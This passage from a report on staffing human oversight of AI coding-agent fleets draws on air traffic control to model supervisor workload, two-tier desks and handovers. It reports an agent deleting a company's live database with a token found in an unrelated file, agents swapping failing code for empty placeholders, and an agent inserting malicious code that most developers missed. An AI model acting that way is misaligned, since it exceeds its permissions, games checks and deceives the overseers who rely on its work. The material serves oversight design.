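This overload differs from a controller's because a controller has to deal with an aircraft that reaches the boundary, while a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. When supervisors of agents have too much to do, they can spend less time on each task until the work fits, and the number of finished tasks keeps rising. In this company the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not go up. He and colleagues took that as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but pointed out that this measure misses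 hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied an unusually favourable case, a single company with no limit on AI spending.

The study counted reviews and measured how long pull requests took. Those written by AI took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. A pull request may spend much of that time waiting, so the measurement doesn't give the minutes of work used in the equation.

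Pull requests from people who run many AI agents seem to be the least likely to be reviewed by someone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of those without traceable AI use. For people operating fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 percent. But that group's share was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so much of the gap reflects who they are or what they work on.

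Some companies have deliberately set the closing time to zero. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others have software review the code, which can also create work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers had about 14 percent more comments per pull request and reviewed 10 percent more pull requests, or about a quarter more comments in total.

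Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that human code review had itself become a constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

How long it takes to start a task depends on the person as well as the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People typically decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction, so an expert can probably supervise more agents than a novice with the same tools.

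The example's four minutes are probably too few for a task whose result someone reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for a single request to Claude, which takes more than 13 minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. With 20 minutes for starting and closing, the example allows three agents. Eight of the 14 experienced developers interviewed for the paper usually ran three sessions at once. The match may be a coincidence, because the supply of separate tasks also limits how many sessions a developer can use.

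### Checks and escalations

Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while people read about five. If an agent wrote without pause for half an hour, a supervisor could read at most half of 1 percent of its output in a minute. Agents also wait for tests to run, so the real share is higher, but the supervisor still needs to know which parts to check.

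Better displays help with that. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans tasks around their dependencies, logs what each agent does and shows which agents need attention. They had 16 developers work through matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tickets 63 percent faster and supervised one more agent at peak. They said tracking the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful when they stepped in to redirect an agent. In the equation's terms, the tool made checks easier but left escalations about as hard as before.

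People may not check on an agent at all during small tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of whom worked for the same company, mostly gave agents small jobs. For these jobs, watching the agent live was optional and reviewing the result was easier. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to how often someone should check on an agent that works for two hours.

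The best published figures on escalations come from the AI companies themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. If the agents took as long as a person would, they needed at least one intervention about every 12 agent-hours, which is close to the example's value. If they worked four times as fast, they needed at least one every three agent-hours, and the example's limit falls to between five and six agents.

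OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is about three agents per person if the agents ran only in working hours, or about one if they ran around the clock. Use varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000.

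Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures from Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. In August, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. A monitoring program checked every action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower program reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, those went to further automated review, which passed about 50 a week to people.

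Reviewing 50 records at ten minutes each takes a little over eight hours a week. Reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full time. The value of the time saved depends on how well the automated review picks the 50, and neither account gives the number of real problems it misses. These escalations concern dangerous or suspicious behaviour and exclude the ordinary questions that agents send to the engineers who started them, so they can't be compared with the example's one escalation in eight agent-hours.

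### Clashes, and one engineer with 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one engineer supervising far more agents than the equation allows. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and had Claude translate more than half a million lines of its code into Rust, another programming language. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once.

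The agents clashed about two minutes after Sumner set them to work on all the files. They shared one copy of the code, and one agent used a version-control command that set aside all the agents' unfinished changes. Another command restored them, and a third wiped out unsaved work. Sumner didn't have the disk space to give each agent its own copy, so he banned those commands and divided the agents into four groups of 16, each with a separate copy. This reduced the number of pairs of agents sharing a copy from 2,016 to 480.

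At the example's rate, clashes among even 480 pairs would have kept two people busy full time, so the ban must have prevented nearly all clashes. Sumner's account shows that a simple rule can remove a whole class of clashes, but not how often agents clash without one. Long and colleagues cite a comparison in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks finished about twice as fast and passed 14 percent more of the tests, so overlap between tasks does some harm even when agents don't destroy each other's work. The rate per pair remains the least certain value in the example.

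A supervisor with 10 percent overhead who must stay within 80 percent can give each of 64 agents 1.3 minutes in two hours, about an eighth of the example's figure. Sumner managed with so little time because he did not supervise the agents one at a time. Two other agents reviewed each agent's changes, and another made the corrections. Sumner read samples of the output and changed the instructions for the whole workflow when he found a recurring fault. At one point agents were replacing code that would not compile with empty placeholders, and changing the reviewers' instructions stopped this within a few hours.

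The project also suited this method. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out its rules with Claude, and he already had the original code to copy and a test suite with more than a million checks. The new version still broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so Sumner was describing his employer's product. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days but does not say how many hours that took.

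### Errors that do not show

The equation measures the time a supervisor spends, on the assumption that this is enough time to notice problems. That assumption is reasonable for a controller, whose display shows when two aircraft are converging, but a supervisor has no comparable signal when an AI agent has misunderstood its task and is producing tidy, plausible work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with one agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made a check fail, or code with a defect that passed every visible check. Participants readily caught the defects that made a check fail, but often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Each participant had only one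 agent to watch, so the result does not depend on the overload of watching several.

Warnings only partly help people catch sabotage by an AI agent. In a study of more than 100 developers that Long and colleagues cite, 94 percent failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the number of jobs the supervisor holds at once. The same person pursues their own goal, grants permissions, judges whether the work is accurate and tries to foresee harm, much like a controller working combined positions. People in that situation tend to accept what the system proposes.

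Controllers can also miss silent errors, such as the Legacy's wrong level over Brazil. These are exceptions in a sector, but any finished piece of agent work may contain one. To find it, the supervisor has to run their own test or trace the reasoning, which takes longer than a glance. If each routine check took five minutes instead of one, the supervisor in the example could handle three agents instead of eight.

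## Designing a two-tier oversight team for agent fleets

Eight agents take all the time the supervisor in the example can safely give. If a second person joins, the two can each run their own agents or divide the work as a sector's planner and executive controllers do. In the divided team, the planner handles tasks before agents start them, and the executive oversees the running agents. A supervisor decides how many such teams to open. Each team runs a desk, a group of agents that one person or one pair supervises as a unit, much as controllers work a sector.

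### One task from request to result

Suppose an online shop wants to change how its website calculates delivery charges. The planner checks what the running agents are doing and finds one already editing the checkout code, so it holds the new task until that agent has finished. The planner then lets the new agent read the price list and change a test copy of the website, but gives it no password for the live one. It also picks 20 past orders with known charges so that someone can test the result.

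The executive takes over when the agent starts. After an hour, the agent asks for access to the live customer database, because the test copy has no foreign addresses. The executive refuses, gets some invented addresses from the planner and lets the agent continue. If the agent had begun to change files outside its task, the executive would have stopped it. When the agent finishes, the planner runs the 20 orders and closes the task.

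*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes four kinds of oversight by developers: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing its output. The planner sets the limits and plans, and the executive watches. Review is harder to assign, because a planner who chose poor test orders won't discover that by running them. For a task that could do serious damage, the executive or someone at another desk should examine the result in addition to the planner.

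Limits matter most where an agent can do damage faster than anyone can react. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms. Its founder had given a coding agent a routine job in a test environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion wiped out the company's live database and its backups, and 30 hours later the founder was still restoring service. A planner could have put the token out of the agent's reach before the job began, whereas an executive would have had to notice it in the time between the agent finding it and using it.

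The division of duties should not be strict. The FAA makes a sector's whole team responsible for the sector, so either person on a desk should be able to stop any agent. The supervisor's job also carries over from the control room. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of air traffic control, where controllers intervene in real time while supervisors watch the workload across several sectors and shift work between them when necessary.

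### How many agents two people can supervise

In the example, each agent takes 8.75 percent of one person's time, and each person has 70 percent of their time available. Two people with separate fleets can therefore supervise 16 agents. If two people instead share one fleet and all its work, they can supervise 16, minus any capacity they lose by talking to each other.

Dividing a job between two people doesn't make it smaller, so the planner has to remove some of it. If good planning halves the number of escalations, each agent needs 9.25 minutes of attention in two hours instead of 10.5, and the pair can supervise 18. Clashes between agents change the comparison:

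| How two people work | Agents, without clashes | Agents, if each pair clashes once in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Apart, on unrelated work | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| Together, sharing all the work | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Together, each talking to the other 5% of the time | 14.9 | 11.8 |
| Together, planning halves escalations | 18.2 | 13.6 |
| Together, planning halves escalations and prevents clashes | 18.2 | 18.2 |

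If the planner and executive also spend 5 percent of their time talking to each other, they can supervise 17 agents instead of 18, only one more than two people could supervise separately.

The pair can handle 18 agents only if both are equally busy. If the planner only started and closed tasks and the executive did everything else, the executive would reach capacity at 16 agents. With 18 agents, the planner has to take about 11 of the 72 routine checks that fall due every two hours. Routine checks suit the planner better than escalations because the checks come at set times. In the FAA's experiment, planners who helped with urgent work tended to neglect longer-range work.

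Planning also takes time. Halving the example's escalations saves 1.25 minutes on a two-hour task and five minutes on an eight-hour one. If the planner spends longer than that on extra preparation, the pair can supervise fewer agents than before, unless the preparation also prevents clashes or damage. The gain is larger when agents need more help. With an escalation every three agent-hours, two people working separately can supervise about 11 agents, and halving the escalations raises that to nearly 15. Preventing damage can matter more than planning time or the number of escalations. If a loss like the one at PocketOS wastes 30 hours of work, spending one extra minute on every task saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one such loss in 1,800 tasks.

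A planner is therefore worth having on the team when they prevent work. Where agents seldom escalate or conflict with each other, two overseers working separately do about as well and need to talk less.

No controlled test of this two-tier design seems to have been published, so the halving is an assumption. Some evidence suggests that people can remove causes of escalation in advance. Aurora (2026) and six other driverless-vehicle companies, including Motional, described their remote-help desks in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles prompted about 90 percent of its vehicles' remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, after engineers improved how the vehicles change lanes. However, the letter gives only these shares, not the total number of requests.

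A second person adds far more to an agent oversight team than to an air traffic sector. In the FAA's simulation with radio alone, a planner let the executive handle only about one more aircraft, because two people can't speak on one frequency at once. People communicate with agents in writing, so two people can write to different agents at the same time.

### Splitting agents between desks

Managers can split a fleet by system, by customer or by risk. Splitting by system puts agents that might change the same files or accounts on the same desk. In an air traffic sector, a cut along the traffic flow left room for 24 aircraft, compared with 21 for a cut across it, because fewer flights had to change teams. With agents, splitting by system reduces the number of clashes that two desks have to settle together. Sixteen agents make 120 pairs, and two desks of eight put 56 of those pairs on the same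 desk and 64 on different desks. Few of those 64 pairs can clash if the desks follow the boundaries between systems, but any of them can if managers divide the agents at random.

Staff also become familiar with particular systems. A company could group its desks into areas of specialization, as the FAA requires its centres to do with sectors, so that a supervisor knows which desks each person can move to.

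Giving each customer its own desk works well when customers have separate data and accounts. The same people oversee a customer's tasks from start to finish, and no agent has to change desks. But if the customers all use one product, agents supervised from different desks will be changing the same code. A large customer can also fill one desk while another has little to do. Splitting a sector lengthwise loses its advantage in a similar way when most of the traffic flies in one strip.

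Splitting agents by risk is like splitting a sector by altitude, which works when few flights climb through the boundary. An agent's risk can change mid-task, as it did at PocketOS, and a strict split would then move the agent to new people at the worst moment. It is safer to keep the agent with the same people and send only the risky action to a specialist. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, likewise sorts actions rather than agents. It separates actions an agent may take alone, actions it must report and actions that need approval, based on their impact and whether they can be reversed.

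Some companies do not divide their fleets among desks. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's remote helpers do not monitor particular vehicles. When a vehicle sends a request, a helper with the right certificate answers it, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from any vehicle. Pooling shortens waits. If helpers are busy 80 percent of the time, a request waits an average of four task lengths when each helper has a separate queue, 1.8 when two share a queue, and almost no time when dozens do.

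A pool of helpers works for Waymo because a helper can answer in seconds from what the vehicle's cameras show. An agent three hours into a programming task may ask a question that a helper who doesn't know the plan can't understand without first reading the history. Desks could still share a queue for simple requests, such as permission to read a common file.

### One planner for several executives

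How many executives one planner can serve depends mostly on how long the tasks last. With two-hour tasks and halved escalations, the planner spends four minutes starting and closing each task and the executive spends 5.25 minutes on checks and escalations, so one planner can't keep two executives fully occupied. With eight-hour tasks, the planner still spends four minutes but the executive spends 21, so one planner can serve five executives. If the planner prepares more thoroughly and spends nine minutes on each task, that number drops to just over two.

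Sharing a planner between sectors made executive controllers wait longer, and it worked best where the same flights crossed both sectors. Sharing a planner between agent desks should likewise work best where their agents use the same systems, because the planner can settle a clash between them without a call. Waiting does less harm with agents than with aircraft, since a task that has not started can stay in the queue, while an aircraft keeps approaching the boundary. An executive's question to the planner is more urgent, because a running agent may be idle until the answer comes.

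Executive controllers in NASA's simulation wanted to know the purpose of each distant planner's plan, so a shared planner overseeing agents should attach a one-line reason to every task. This planner misses less than a shared planner in a control room does, because exchanges with agents are in writing and anyone can read them later.

### Opening and merging desks

A control centre opens a sector before the traffic arrives, because briefing the new team adds work for the old one. This problem is worse on a desk that oversees agents. An executive with eight agents has 20 percent of their time free. Briefing a colleague on four of those agents, at five minutes each, takes 20 minutes of work, which would be spread over 100 minutes.

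Unlike aircraft, agents can be split between desks without a handover briefing, because the new desk can take only new tasks and leave the running agents where they are. If eight agents are on staggered two-hour tasks, one finishes every 15 minutes, so the old desk has four left after an hour. The supervisor can also reverse the usual order and staff the new desk before the planner admits more work. A control centre supervisor has to guess when the peak will come, but a company that starts its own agents largely decides that for itself. Desks that serve outside customers are closer to a control centre. Waymo, for example, plans its staffing from figures on requests by city and time of day.

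A low workload is not enough reason to merge two desks. At Überlingen the traffic was light, but the controller had to work at two separate workstations. A supervisor should merge desks only if the alerts from both will appear on one screen and traffic is likely to stay low for a while. SKYbrary's 30 to 40 minutes is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested it on agents.

Staff on a quiet desk also lose practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended oversight of AI agents degrades the overseer, and that training can then reinforce the poor oversight. This could happen if developers trained new agents on approvals from people who had stopped reading what they approved. Supervisors can reduce the loss of skill by training people for both the planner's and executive's seats, as control centres do, and rotating them.

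### What a handover note must hold

When a desk changes hands, the next executive needs to know whatever the agents' logs do not make obvious. Each item below answers a failure that air traffic control has already met:

| In the note | Failure in air traffic control |
|---|---|
| The task, and the result that will count as finished | A crew and the controllers expected different levels after Brasília |
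| Permissions in force, including temporary ones and when they end | A heading missing from the label goes unnoticed in the next sector |
| Which facts a person has confirmed, and which only the agent has reported | In Brazil the computer copied a wrong level from strip to strip |
| Questions waiting for an answer, and who owes it | Nobody acted on the DC-9's two minutes of silence near Zagreb |
| Agents that must stay apart | After a split, two converging aircraft may have different controllers |

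The new executive should then open the agents' own records and check a few of these items, as a controller checks that a label is on the right radar target before accepting a handoff. Agents can pause during the check.

Facts that seldom change belong in a document separate from the handover note. According to the FAA's *Section 2. Sector Information Binders*, every centre sector has a binder with required contents, and the local manager decides its format. A desk's binder could list the systems it covers, the actions that always need approval and the people to call when something breaks, which would keep the note short. Shifts also need to overlap. Waymo's example shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., overlapping by an hour at each change.

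### Who owns an agent that crosses desks

Every agent should have one owner, the desk that answers its questions and can stop it. If the task moves permanently to another desk's system, ownership should move too, but only once the new desk accepts it. If the new desk doesn't respond, the old desk keeps the agent. Often the agent needs only one change in the other system, and the other desk can approve that change, with its own conditions, while the owner keeps the agent, as in a point-out between sectors.

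For the last miles before a sector boundary, the pilot talks to one controller while another is responsible for the aircraft. Desks overseeing agents can avoid this mismatch because an agent can pause at the boundary until the new desk accepts it and the planner then replaces its permissions.

Agents are also harder to place than aircraft, because an aircraft is in one sector at a time, while an agent can hold passwords for five systems and act in all of them within a minute. The same desk should therefore own an agent wherever it acts, while the desk in charge of each system decides who may change that system. When two agents clash across a boundary, one desk needs to say aloud which agent will hold still, as controllers do with converging jets. Otherwise both agents may stop, or both may make the same correction. Tesla prevents similar confusion among its remote operators by letting them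 connect only to vehicles its software assigns to them.

Agents can also start other agents. A simple rule is to assign these to the desk that owns the first agent and count them towards that desk's limit. Under a related rule in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), when agents delegate work or cross between organisations, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that assigns work to agents) should keep oversight of the whole chain.

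### What to hold back when staff are short

If one member of a pair with 18 agents goes home sick, the other can supervise about eight. The supervisor then has the same options as a control centre, which can find another person, move work elsewhere or reduce the traffic. Zoox, another robotaxi company, similarly monitors how busy its helpers are. When they are stretched, it brings in more of them, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.

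The supervisor should hold back new tasks first, because a queued task causes only delay. Other things being equal, short tasks should wait longest because they take more attention per agent-hour. In the example, a two-hour task takes 5.25 minutes per agent-hour, and an eight-hour task that is no harder to start and close takes 3.75. The supervisor can then pause running agents, starting with those that can make irreversible changes and ending with those that only read and summarise.

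Stopping an agent is not always safe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents act in unfamiliar situations or have already done something irreversible. An agent stopped halfway through moving records may leave some of them in neither place, so the planner should mark safe stopping points before the task starts. The agent also needs a safe default for when nobody answers its request. Aurora's driverless trucks, for example, make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. An agent should normally wait, and never treat silence as approval.

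The supervisor should limit the number of agents according to how many people are at the desk. The supervisor should also track how long reviews take as well as how many are completed, because people may be tempted to shorten checks to keep the number of finished tasks high. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, proposes fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that never go through automatically, and a second check by a different system. Fewer requests help a short-staffed desk only if those that remain are the important ones. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) frames the choice of whether to ask as a trade-off between interrupting a person and risking an irreversible error.

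### Tiered arrangements in use

Driverless-vehicle companies run the largest arrangements with public figures. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number of vehicles on the road per helper is confidential and must be lower. At 400,000 trips a week, the helpers' paid time comes to about one and three-quarter minutes per trip. Each helper can cover many more vehicles than the example's supervisor can cover agents, partly because helpers make no routine checks. Waymo reports that vehicles resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a helper answers. An agent could likewise continue with a safe part of its task and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

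Waymo's second tier is a senior team in the United States that deals with collisions, the police and towing. Motional's helpers can pass problems to on-site supervisors. Neither company has an equivalent of the planner who prepares each trip, so they show that tiers of escalation can work at scale, but they don't test a planner and executive pair. Their safety case also depends on vehicles rejecting bad advice. According to Senator Markey's office, every company claimed that its vehicles would do so, but a federal investigation of an accident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on the claim.

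Customer service has a role closer to the executive controller's. Cresta, which sells AI agents for customer conversations, offers an operations centre where agents request help when uncertain and people guide them or take over. The description is Cresta's own and includes no measured results.

Other designs automate part of the upper tier. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system for checking medical answers, AI agents review the work of agents at their own level or below and follow rules to pass difficult cases upwards, sometimes to human clinicians. The agents that asked for a clinician were often more confident than the others, so an executive who looked only at agents reporting doubt would have missed many of those cases. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (2026) proposes an automatic planner for aircraft. Software divides the airspace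 based on traffic, and the aircraft already in a sector admit a new one only if its flight plan causes no conflict. A fleet could apply the same test to tasks if each agent declared beforehand which files and accounts it would change.

Anthropic's agents already do some of this upper-tier work. Neely, citing an essay by Marek Kowalkiewicz, reports that the share of the company's agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10 to 22 percent in six months. These are one company's internal figures, reported second-hand, and they do not measure whether people had less to do as a result.

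### What law and policy require

Rules on oversight generally require that a person can intervene, but do not specify how the team is structured. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, will require that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk AI systems. It sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

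The Singapore Consensus, which is nonbinding guidance, recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk and reversibility of each action. Developers may relax this requirement as an agent proves reliable. Speeki's *Human oversight in the age of AI agents* describes a three-tier model from a Berkeley paper, in which software monitors routine actions, expert reviewers handle unusual ones and a senior committee decides the most serious. A committee can set policy for a fleet but is unlikely to be available when an agent needs a decision overnight, so someone on duty still needs the authority to refuse an action.

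US drone rules may soon require two tiers of oversight. Under the FAA's proposal for flights beyond the operator's sight, an operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all of a company's drones, according to Pilot Institute, a training firm. AirData, a drone software vendor, describes the second role as a flight coordinator who monitors several aircraft and intervenes when needed. The final rule has been under regulatory review since 10 July and is due by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

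For driverless vehicles, Senator Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for remote helpers' location, qualifications, connection delays and reporting. His office's report argues that the standards should be stricter for vehicles with no human driver on board. The location rule would mainly affect Waymo, the only one of the seven companies that has helpers abroad, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The announced standards do not include how many vehicles one person may cover.

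Until such rules exist, companies set their own, which differ widely. Waymo certifies helpers separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certificates at once after a mistake. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives helpers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, with a lunch break and other breaks during which they must leave their workstations.
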